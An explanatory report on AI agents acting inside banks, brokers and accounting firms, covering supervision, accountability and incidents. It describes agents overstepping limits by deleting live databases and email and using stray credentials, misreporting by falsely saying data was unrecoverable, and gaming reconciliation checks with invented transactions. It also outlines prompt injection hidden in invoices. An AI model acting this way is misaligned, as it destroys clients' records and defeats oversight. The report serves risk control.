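# AI agents that act inside regulated firms: who answers for their actions and how to supervise them

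## What changes when an AI tool acts instead of drafting?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out steps in other software. A chatbot can write a payment instruction for someone to send, but an agent with access to the payment system can send it itself. Over the past two years, banks, brokers, investment advisers, accountants and law firms have begun to connect agents to their ledgers and client files, and in some cases to payment systems and the portals they use to file documents with courts and tax offices. These firms are regulated, which means they need a licence or registration to operate and owe duties to a supervisor that can inspect them, fine them or take the licence away. When an agent makes a mistake at one of these firms, the mistake may already be part of an official record by the time a person sees it.

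The main supervisors in the United States and the United Kingdom are:

- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees US investment advisers, brokers and the disclosures of listed companies.
- The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body under the SEC, writes and enforces rules for US brokers.
- The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation divide the supervision of US banks among them.
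- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of companies listed in the US.
- The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how UK financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.
- The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, watches over the financial soundness of UK banks and insurers.
- The Financial Reporting Council sets standards for UK auditors and inspects the larger audits.
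- The Solicitors Regulation Authority supervises solicitors in England and Wales; in the US that job falls to state courts and bar associations.

### How an agent works

An agent is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, which takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot read or change a ledger by itself, so an ordinary program, called a wrapper, does this for it. The wrapper gives the model a goal ("match the March supplier invoices to the payments"), a list of tools, and instructions for requesting each one. The model then produces either plain prose or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, for instance to fetch invoice 4417. The wrapper carries out the request, adds the result to the text the model works from, and runs the model again. The next output might be a request for the bank statement, and the one after that a request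 to mark the invoice as paid. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the job is finished or the wrapper reaches a limit on steps or spending.

Unlike older automation such as a payroll script, an AI agent works without a sequence of steps written in advance. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert's account of what FINRA staff have heard from brokers, describes agents as systems that plan, decide and act "without predefined rules or logic programming". Larger installations chain several agents, so that one agent's output becomes the next one's input. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) calls the arrangement of these agents (which ones run, in what order, and with what information) a hidden policy layer, because rearranging them can change the financial outcome even if the model stays the same.

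Whether an agent's call can do damage depends on its credential, the password, key or token that lets it into a system and fixes what it can do there. The loop itself doesn't distinguish a harmless lookup from a dangerous deletion, since each is a line or two of structured text. If the token permits only reading, a request to delete returns an error, but if it carries write access (permission to create, change or delete records), the deletion goes through whether or not anybody wanted it, as happened at the software company PocketOS.

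In *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA commissioned, Sheldon Mills (2026) complains that people now apply the word "agentic" to older rules-based workflows with little real autonomy. He reserves it for systems that work out their own approach to a task, pick their own tools and judge when a person needs to be consulted. Survey respondents may use the word more loosely, so the deployment figures cited later may include some of those older workflows.

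### A drafted entry and a posted one

A journal entry is a dated bookkeeping record that debits one account and credits another by the same amount. A firm might use an AI tool at month end to draft entries for costs it has not yet been billed for. The tool finds a purchase order for legal work and drafts an entry for £40,000. The bookkeeper who has to post it remembers that the law firm's bill arrived last week and is already in the ledger, so she deletes the draft, and the mistake wastes only a minute of her time.

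If the tool has write access and posts the entry itself, the same £40,000 goes into the ledger and overstates the month's costs by that amount. Nobody removed a control on purpose. The bookkeeper used to glance at the entry because a person had to post it, and the firm's written procedures may never have listed that glance as a check.

The bookkeeper would have made mistakes too, but one at a time and not all of the same kind. An agent that misreads how the firm marks billed orders will probably misread every order in the queue, and it can post hundreds of entries in a morning. In Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, attributed the new risks of agents primarily to "the ability for something to be done at pace". Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's note on a global survey,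 highlights the warning that errors become harder to detect, and may spread, as decision-making becomes more automated.

Once the agent posts an entry to the general ledger, it becomes part of a system of record, the database that a firm treats as the authoritative version of its books. Other people and programs use the ledger to produce the monthly accounts, the tax return and the capital figures that a bank sends to its supervisor, without checking where each line came from. To correct the £40,000 entry, the firm has to find it, post a reversing entry, explain both, and perhaps amend a filing. A wrong ledger entry is still one of the easier mistakes to fix, because bookkeeping has a standard way to correct it, whereas a payment to the wrong account may never be recovered.

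Drafting also carries risk, because human review can fail. Mills points out that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to review, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model's output. A bookkeeper who clears 200 drafts an hour, for example, barely reads them. How much protection a firm loses by letting the agent post entries itself depends on how well people were reviewing its drafts.

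AI agents are also doing more work between human checks. The Mills Review cites measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI systems on software tasks. In March 2024, leading models working alone could complete tasks of up to roughly 4 minutes of human work with a success rate of about 50 per cent. By February 2026, that limit had risen to 12 hours. Bookkeeping is different from software work and would require a much higher success rate. Still, an agent that can do the equivalent of a long working day's work can make a great many tool calls before anyone would naturally check on it.

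### Levels of authority

Most firms use arrangements between drafting and acting freely. Han distinguishes four levels of delegated authority. The table, based on Han's examples, shows what each level permits in three kinds of financial work.

| Level | Lending | Money-laundering alerts | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieve credit data | Retrieve evidence | Retrieve market data |
| Recommend | Recommend loan terms | Recommend what to do with the alert | Propose trades |
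| Act with approval | Issue terms that a person has approved | Close or escalate the alert | Submit approved orders |
| Act autonomously | Approve, refuse or price the loan | Monitor and act | Execute and adapt trades |

Han's main example is a credit agent that summarises an applicant's file and leaves the decision to a human reviewer. If the bank authorises the same agent to refuse the loan, it must later be able to explain that refusal and support an audit of it. The model may be identical in both cases, but the bank has to keep more evidence when the agent makes the decision. In Han's experiment on credit data from the scoring company FICO, a routine refresh of the model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, which was enough to carry it across the lending threshold, so an auditor who has only the refreshed model cannot reproduce the original refusal.

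The Mills Review covers similar ground from the other side, by asking what is left for the human to do. Its autonomy spectrum has five positions, which Mills illustrates mostly with consumer finance:

- **Operator:** the person uses AI on demand, for instance to summarise the terms of an account.
- **Collaborator:** person and AI plan and act together, as when they compare savings products and refine the choice.
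- **Consultant:** the AI leads and the person gives guidance. It builds a plan for switching accounts and asks for preferences.
- **Approver:** the AI prepares an application or a transfer, and the person authorises the key steps.
- **Observer:** the AI executes continuously within limits that the person set beforehand, and logs what it did for later review.

Han's "act with approval" and "act autonomously" correspond closely to Mills's approver and observer. The lower positions match less neatly, and Mills is not quite consistent about the consultant. In the executive summary, the AI recommends and the human decides, but in the diagram the AI leads. This hardly matters for a firm's books, because the bookkeeper still checks entries in some form before they count in every position up to and including the approver. With an observer, the only review comes after the entries already count.

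Both scales describe what a firm intends an agent to do, so they describe the agent reliably only if its credential enforces the assigned level of authority. Suppose a firm classes an agent as "recommend" but connects it to the ledger with a token that also permits posting, because that was quicker to set up. Nothing outside the model then stops the agent from posting. Ruppert lists this among the risks for brokers, noting that agents may act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority".

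### The accountability gap

Several parties shape what a bank's agent does. One company trains the model and may update it on its own schedule. Another may build the agent product, and a third may host it. Inside the bank, engineers pick the tools and credentials, and a business team writes the instructions. But the legal duty stays with the bank, so the bank has to answer when a supervisor asks why the agent refused a loan or posted an entry. The accountability gap is the mismatch between those who can shape or explain an agent's behaviour and those who must answer for it.

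Outside suppliers widen the gap. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of financial firms reported workflows built on external foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI and Google supply. Han shows that a provider's update can leave a bank unable to recreate its own past decisions even though the bank changed nothing. *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, takes a related point from the Mills Review: platforms and model providers may influence what happens to consumers as much as regulated firms do, but without equivalent obligations.

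Regulators, firms and AI vendors disagree about who should be held responsible. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated institution, their most common answer, compared with 18% of firms and 16% of vendors. Firms (35%) and vendors (39%) most often preferred to decide case by case. About a fifth to a quarter of each favoured sharing responsibility, compared with 9% of regulators. These opinions do not change anyone's legal position, but a firm that expects a case-by-case discussion with its supervisor may find that the supervisor considers the firm primarily responsible.

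### What firms have deployed

The best recent figures are British. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA, came out on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full version, which had the detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Firms could report more than one kind of use:

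| Use of agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Decision support | 80% |
| Executing actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Broad autonomy, with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

No more than 9% expected to use agents for executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year.

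The 2% is reassuringly low, at about two of the 105 firms. The 46% matters more for deciding who checks what. A firm whose agent posts every supplier invoice under £5,000 without anyone reading it first would presumably count itself in the 46%. Some of that group may also be using old workflow software under a new label. Controls seem to lag behind. DIGIT reports that 94% of the full-survey firms had firmwide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

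The 80% figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole sector. The survey was voluntary (Burges Salmon, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026), and firms with something to report on AI were probably more likely to complete the long form. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, whose global sample included 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions, reported in April 2026 that 52% were adopting agentic AI, with more than half of those still piloting it. The surveys differ in date, country and sample, so comparing them gives little evidence of growth. Both suggest that firms mostly use agents for internal work. In the UK, productivity and coding agents were the most common types, and only 16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications.

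There is no comparable count for US brokers. Ruppert names six types of agent that FINRA's member firms are beginning to explore, but gives no numbers for any of them. The six types are for conversation, software development, fraud detection, surveillance of trades and money laundering, process automation, and trade execution.

All these figures concern agents that firms run themselves, but customers also use their own agents to access firms' systems. Some firms support this. *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* (Chmiel, 2026) cites a trade-press count of at least ten brokers and platform vendors that connected agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026. One of them, eToro, lets investors hand trades to their own agents inside sub-accounts with a fixed budget. Other agents gain access without the firm's agreement. In October, the Axios report *Unvetted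 AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026) said that major US banks were detecting third-party agents inside customer accounts, usually because the customer had handed over a username and password, which most banks' guidelines forbid. Some of the agents appeared to take steps that the customer had not asked for, and many banks could not tell whether the customer was directing the activity. Mills's sources were mostly unnamed, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", although sources told her it had begun blocking third-party agents. In these cases the bank did not choose the agent, write its instructions or decide what it may do, and the agent uses the customer's own credentials, which give it all the customer's powers. Most banks have authorised read-only access for such agents or are moving that way, which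 lets an agent view balances without moving money.

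## How do agents come to delete or change records that nobody told them to touch?

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car-rental businesses. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day, while he still believed that three months of data were gone. PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, replied a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by its engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The two accounts agree on the order of events. They differ mainly on how much access the customer had to grant and what happened to the backups.

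### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, a code-writing tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the software where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into what Crane calls a "credential mismatch". The agent looked for a way around the problem, where a cautious employee would have stopped and asked for the right login. A firm can prevent this first step by programming the wrapper to end the job and alert a person whenever a login fails.

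PocketOS had safety rules, but only as sentences in the text the model reads. The rule the agent later quoted forbids destructive "git commands" (commands to the program that stores versions of code). Deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Whoever wrote the rule would surely have wanted it to cover a database too, but the model had to infer that.

The agent then searched for another credential and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. If PocketOS had let the agent read only the files it needed, or had kept its tokens in a password vault, the agent would not have found this one.

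Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted the deletion of live storage volumes. He writes that Railway didn't warn him of this when he created it, and that every Railway token is "effectively root", or all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, such as staging. He concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. With a staging-only token, Railway's system would probably have rejected a request to delete a live volume. But none of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to managing domains, as Crane thought his was. Finer permissions were available only through a separate login route meant for outside apps.

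The deletion took one request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to control the service, and Crane says it took nine seconds. When a person deletes a volume on Railway's website, the company waits 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer can cancel during that time. The older API route that the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added it, and if it had done so a week earlier, Crane could have reversed the deletion himself. He wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a reply to a text message.

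The backups seemed to have been deleted along with the database. Railway kept them in the same volume, and its documentation said that wiping a volume deletes them, though Crane calls that warning "buried". The newest copy he could reach was three months old. A recent backup at a different company, under a credential the agent could not find, would have limited the loss to whatever had changed since that copy. Railway turned out to hold separate off-site copies for disasters. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen.

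The data was recoverable, but for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell Crane whether he would get it back. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane switched to the three-month-old copy and spent the day helping customers rebuild newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. Railway blamed much of the delay on a support engineer who thought someone was already working on the ticket (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). Once Crane reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, the company restored the data within 30 minutes (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). A recovery procedure agreed in advance, with a named contact, would have saved most of that day.

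Cooper told Leib that the cause was a "rogue customer AI" to which the customer had granted a token with full permissions. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and both seem to have stayed silent. The closest thing to an explanation from Cursor is a reply in a support forum thread titled *Critical incident*, apparently written by a member of staff, to a different user, whose Documents folder an agent had deleted. The reply calls destructive commands outside the project folder "a known issue". Cursor's protection for files outside that folder covers only the agent's editing tools, so a delete command run in the terminal bypasses it. On Windows, such a command runs with all of the user's permissions, anywhere on the disk. The request that destroyed the PocketOS volume was also a terminal command.

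Afterwards Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and it listed the rules it had broken, including "I guessed instead of verifying". The list is weak evidence, though Crane treats it as an admission. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation in front of it, and that agents can be sycophantic. An angry question therefore tends to get an apology. The record of the request to Railway is better evidence of what the agent did. Still, one guess in the list, that deleting a staging volume would affect nothing outside staging, fits the sequence of events well.

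Crane stresses that he was using the best model on sale, with explicit safety rules, and concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". The incident supports his conclusion, because the controls that would have stopped the deletion were all outside the model.

### Instructions that the agent ignores or loses

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was nine days into building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. By SaaStr's account, Lemkin, unlike PocketOS, had declared a freeze on all changes, and he had repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing code, then deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

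A warning in the text a model works from, even in capital letters, makes some outputs less likely but not impossible. In this case, the agent's database queries had come back empty, which looked like a fault to repair, and that competed with the instruction to do nothing. Replit had no setting that would have enforced the freeze. Lemkin also hadn't known that the test and live versions of his app shared one database, so experiments in the test version could affect live data.

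Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", Fortune reported. He announced that Replit would automatically separate test and live databases and was building a planning mode, in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. Separating the databases protects live data even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. SaaStr was less sure about the planning mode, because a user who wants the agent to do some work during a freeze must still turn the mode off.

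The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, but he did. SaaStr describes the false claim as deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's backup documentation, so an unfounded guess would explain the claim just as well. The difference hardly matters to the person trying to save the data. Lemkin told Fortune that next time he would challenge the agent's claim.

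An agent can also lose an instruction partway through a long job. A model can work from only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the job fills the window, many wrappers replace the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model carries on as though nobody had given it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to her email. Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. She told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent summarizes earlier parts of a conversation to make room for more. Yue thinks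 the agent lost her instruction in that process, and it began deleting her email.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. Within about three minutes, Yue told the agent not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capitals, but it kept issuing commands to throw away everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. She could not halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes. That worked because it shut down the wrapper, whereas her messages had only given the model more text.

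Reports differ on how much email Yue lost. Goldman (2026) writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that she lost her entire inbox, Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of messages, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempted deletion. The cause is also not fully settled. Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one.

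Whichever it was, her weeks of successful testing hadn't revealed the failure, because the test inbox was too small to trigger it. An accountancy firm could easily make the same mistake. It might test an agent on one client's invoices for one month, with an instruction to leave closed periods alone, and then give it five years of ledgers for every client.

### Acting on a wrong picture of the system

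Sometimes an agent does the job it was given, but on the wrong records. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* is a post-mortem by Alexey Grigorev, the founder of the online course community DataTalks.Club. In early 2026 he was moving a second website to Amazon's cloud service using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Terraform, a program that builds and removes servers and databases from a written description. He wanted the new site to share infrastructure with the course platform. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that Claude had advised against this.

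Terraform keeps a file that lists what it has already built. If that file is missing or out of date, Terraform may build a second copy of something or treat a live system as safe to delete. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small set-up mistake on Grigorev's new laptop, which left the automation unable to identify what existed and what was safe to delete. The agent created duplicates by mistake. When it tried to remove them, it destroyed the live system along with its database and recovery snapshots, erasing two and a half years of records.

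Removing the duplicates was sensible, but the agent had no reliable way to tell them from the original. Amazon restored the data within 24 hours, after Grigorev had paid for faster support. He blamed himself for treating Terraform's "plan, apply, and destroy" as something he could delegate. Chandler notes that he responded by adding backups, daily restore tests, and deletion protection in Terraform and Amazon's settings, but changed nothing about the agent. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev explains that he prefers limiting an agent's access to listing forbidden commands, because there are a great many ways to delete a database and a list would have to include them all.

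Duplicates are common in bookkeeping. Two invoices from one supplier for the same amount may be one bill entered twice, or they may be separate bills for March and April rent. The lease may show which, but the agent may never have seen it. If the invoice numbers are missing, an agent with permission to delete may well remove a real debt from the books.

An executive at Sage, the accounting-software company, had a similar problem on a smaller scale when a test agent acted on a plausible guess and deleted an invoice. The agent later denied having sent an email, which was false, like the Replit agent's claim about recovery. The log of an agent's tool calls is a more reliable record of what it did than the agent's own account.

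The risk from guessing also grows with the number of steps. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step "becomes chaotic over a 20-step autonomous workflow". If the steps are independent and the agent never catches its own mistakes, its chance of completing all 20 without an error is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. To complete 99% of such jobs without an error, it would need to get about 99.95% of its steps right. Real agents do correct some of their mistakes, and models have improved since Anadkat spoke in February. But their mistakes aren't independent. An agent that has wrongly concluded that a volume belongs to staging will take the next several steps on that basis, and each will look reasonable given the one before.

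### Permissions wider than the job

These errors could destroy something only if the agent had a credential that allowed it. Amazon made that argument about its own coding agent, Kiro. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service the previous December. Engineers had allowed it to make changes, and it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working in.

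Amazon disputed this account and called the episode user error, not AI error. It said the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said the interruption affected a single cost-reporting service in one region.

Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion, whoever or whatever asked for it. This is the case for least privilege, the rule that a user or agent should have only the access its present task needs. But the agent also helps explain the deletion. Employees in most firms can do far more in their computer systems than their jobs require, and firms have tolerated this because few people look for ways to use the extra access. An engineer who can delete a whole environment will seldom do so to fix a fault, but an agent working through possible fixes may try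 it within seconds. At PocketOS, the all-powerful token had caused no harm while only people knew where it was.

Many existing safeguards are also designed for a person at a screen. Railway's 48-hour delay applied on the website but not to the route the agent took, and Cursor's file protection covers the editor but not the terminal. "Every tool we've built is for a human in the loop," Crane told Leib. To find out what its agent could destroy, a firm therefore has to check every request the agent's credentials would allow, not just the buttons its staff use.

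### Instructions hidden in documents

In all these cases the destructive step came from the agent's own error, but an outsider can also cause one on purpose. A model receives its user's instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts it should obey. If someone puts a sentence that reads like an instruction in an invoice or an email, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A human reader may not be able to see the sentence, because text in a tiny or white font, or in a part of the file that doesn't appear on the page, can still reach the model.

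Regulated firms are exposed to hidden instructions because reading documents from strangers is a large part of their work. An accounts team receives invoices from suppliers it has never met, and a law firm receives files from the other side in a dispute. If an agent reads incoming invoices and can also edit the supplier list, a sentence hidden in an invoice might lead it to change a supplier's bank details. The fraudster would not need a password, because the agent would use the firm's. In the logs, the change would look like any other update by the agent.

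Developers train models to resist instructions in the documents they read and put filters in front of the models, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Warning the agent to ignore these instructions also helps somewhat, but the warning is just more text that the agent may fail to follow, like Lemkin's instructions in capital letters. It is safer not to let any agent that reads outside documents change bank details.

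### How often it happens

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often agents delete or change records without being told to. These cases are public because the people involved wrote about them, often in anger. Agents that finished their work without incident did not make the news, and firms with more to lose from publicity than PocketOS have probably kept some accidents quiet. Chandler cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. A count of reported cases grows with the number of agents in use and the attention they get, so it is a poor measure of the risk in any one job.

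Newer models still delete records that nobody told them to touch. In July 2026, a report on a Russian security site, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), described how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. Two months later, a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

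In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The fall shows that models differ widely in how readily they do what the PocketOS agent did, so a firm's risk can change when its vendor changes the model. The 3.1% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary jobs go wrong, because the test environment was weakened and most office tasks offer no stray token to pick up. If one job in a thousand offered one, and the test rate carried over, the agent would misuse a credential in about three of every 100,000 jobs, a volume a large bank could reach quickly.

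The rate in real use may differ from the rate in the test. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The test also doesn't cover the other causes. Grigorev's agent, for example, didn't need a stray credential, because he had given it the access it used.

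### The same deletion in a client ledger

Most of these cases happened outside regulated firms. PocketOS serves car-rental businesses, SaaStr and DataTalks.Club are online communities, and Yue was sorting her own email. The cases are still good evidence of how agents fail, since a token or a context window works the same way at a bank. But many regulated firms have stricter access controls and better backups than a start-up does, so the cases are poor evidence of how often such failures happen there.

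But the consequences would be more serious. Suppose an agent at a small broker deletes the client ledger, and the newest usable copy is three months old. The broker can't be sure what each client owns. It can try to rebuild the ledger as Crane did, from outside sources: bank statements, trade confirmations, and the records of the custodian that holds the shares. Meanwhile, clients ask to withdraw money, and the broker doesn't know whether they have it. If it pays out on the old balances, some clients will get money that belongs to others.

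Even a full recovery would leave problems to fix. After Crane restored his old backup, his newest customers were missing from his database, but the payment system still had them and kept billing them. He expected the clean-up to take weeks. A broker in that position might hold shares for a client missing from its own ledger, and any statement or tax form it had produced in the meantime would be wrong. It would also have to explain itself to a regulator that could take away its permission to trade. PocketOS faced no such regulator, though it had to answer to its customers and perhaps to their lawyers.

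Deletions are easier to notice than incorrect changes. Crane, Lemkin, Yue and Grigorev all found out quickly because something they needed had vanished. If an agent merges two clients with similar names, or moves 40 payments to the wrong accounts, the database still opens and nothing looks missing. Such errors are much less likely to reach the press, or the firm's own managers before the next audit.

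## How do false entries get into books, client files and filings?

A false ledger entry has a date, an account and an amount, just as a true one does, so telling them apart requires checking the invoice or bank statement. Some false entries come from misreading, as when an agent reads a 7 as a 1. Others are fabricated entries, which are records, figures, citations or reports of completed work that an AI tool produces without any basis. Fabricated entries are often harder to catch because agents tend to produce them where the software requires an answer, and an answer made up to meet the requirement is usually accepted.

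### Why an agent makes an entry up

A language model produces text that fits the text before it, so an agent filling in an invoice number may enter a plausible one without having read the invoice. Accounting software can make this worse by requiring a supplier, a date and an expense category before it saves a bill. An agent that leaves one of them blank gets an error message and tries again, and an invented date clears the error as well as the real one would.

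A bookkeeper with an incomplete bill can set it aside and phone the supplier in the morning. An agent can pause like this only if the firm has given it a way to, such as an "unresolved" status or a tool for sending a colleague a question. Otherwise it has to fill in the missing field or abandon the job.

Checks on totals have the same weakness. In a bank reconciliation, a bookkeeper compares the ledger's cash balance with the bank statement's and finds the reason for each difference. Software can easily test whether the balances agree, but not whether the reasons are true, so an entry for exactly the missing amount will always pass. Accountants call such an entry a plug, and people post plugs too, especially when a deadline is close.

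AI researchers distinguish hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but untrue text, from reward hacking, in which it meets the measure of success without doing the work. A plug, a figure entered just to make accounts balance, is closer to reward hacking. A model that knows more will presumably hallucinate less, but a more capable model may also be better at finding a false entry that passes checks.

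### How £600 gets into a tax return

Take a small UK investment adviser that is closing its books for March. Its ledger shows £48,200 in the bank, but the bank statement shows £47,600 because the firm accidentally paid a £600 software bill twice and recorded only one payment. The supplier owes the firm £600.

The agent's job is to reconcile the account. It finds no second invoice, so it posts £600 to "miscellaneous expense". Cash in the ledger falls to £47,600, the difference is now zero, and the check passes. The correct entry would also have reduced cash by £600, but would have recorded the supplier's debt in place of an expense. If nobody corrects the entry before the year end, and the firm pays corporation tax at the main rate of 25%, these are the effects:

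| Record | Effect of the agent's entry |
|---|---|
| Cash at bank | None: the figure is right |
| Money owed by the supplier | £600 missing |
| Expenses for the year | £600 too high |
| Corporation tax | £150 too low |
| Capital in the return to the FCA | £450 too low |

April's reconciliation starts from the agreed March balance, so nothing prompts anyone to look for the £600 or ask the supplier for it. If the supplier notices and returns the money in May, the bank balance will be £600 higher than the ledger, and the agent will have another difference to explain. If it looks up how the firm treated earlier differences, it will find a precedent for posting them to miscellaneous expense.

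A £600 plug can hide errors large enough to concern a supervisor, because a reconciliation difference is a net figure. The firm could have been £600 short because the ledger lacked a payment of £20,600 and a receipt of £20,000. If the £20,000 belonged to a client, the firm would be holding client money that its books didn't show, and the same plug would have hidden this.

### A year of real accounts

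The best-known demonstration is *AccountingBench*, a test published in July 2025 by Penrose, a New York start-up. It used a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue and compared each model's books with a certified accountant's. The models closed the books month by month. They could search the transaction records and write small programs, but no person checked their work between months.

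Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini stopped before finishing a single month. Claude 4 and Grok 4 stayed above 95% accuracy for the first several months. Grok's accuracy then dropped sharply, while Claude's declined gradually and ended below 85%. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes Penrose's figures for the strongest models, whose balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first close but later differed by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

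The models had still been passing the reconciliation checks. According to Penrose, they invented transactions, or pulled in unrelated ones, to make the numbers add up. Users in a Hacker News discussion, copied on frontpage, quoted this line from one agent's working notes in the report: "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference".

Members of the Penrose team said in the discussion that they had put explicit instructions against gaming the checks into the prompt. Gaming became less common at first, but the models eventually ignored the instructions. One team member wrote that the errors looked more like reward hacking than pure hallucination. A full context window was not the whole explanation either, because Penrose started each month with a fresh context and let the model look up its earlier decisions.

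Errors in the ledger carried over from month to month. One bank account began a month more than $100,000 off its statement balance, and the models couldn't make sense of the difference. They tended either to do nothing or to make a first pass without removing duplicates, so the next month started with worse books. The first month had gone well partly because its opening balances were clean and the models could copy how similar transactions had been treated in the previous eight months.

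The test covered one company, and Penrose reported the best of three runs for each model, so a typical run was probably somewhat worse. The models are also well over a year old, and current ones make fewer mistakes. But an agent that builds on last month's ledger will carry forward any errors in it, however good the model is, unless someone finds them first.

Having an accountant in charge seems to make a large difference. Public Accountant also describes a Stanford and MIT study of accountants who used AI bookkeeping tools. They closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner on average and kept more detailed ledgers, with no fall in quality. Those accountants could still question what the software produced.

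### How good current models are

The most informative recent test of bookkeeping is APEX-Accounting, which the data company Mercor built with Ramp, a maker of finance software. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes 160 tasks set in ten invented companies, each frozen at a month end. Forty-two accounting experts with a median of 11 years' experience helped build the test. A task might be to reconcile two accounts, post a batch of bills, explain why costs differ from the budget, or work out what the company owes for services it has not yet been billed for. The agent gets a short request like one a manager would send an accountant, and must find the relevant files, 7.5 per task on average, and answer in a message. Another model marks the answer against about 14 yes-or-no criteria.

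In July 2026 the best of nine models, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. Muse Spark 1.1 met 52.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.5%. These scores include credit for partly correct work, but one wrong line in a ledger makes the balance wrong. Benchek and colleagues therefore also ran every task eight times with each model. No model got more than 21.5% of the 160 tasks completely right in at least one attempt, and none got more than 2.6%, or about four tasks, right in all eight.

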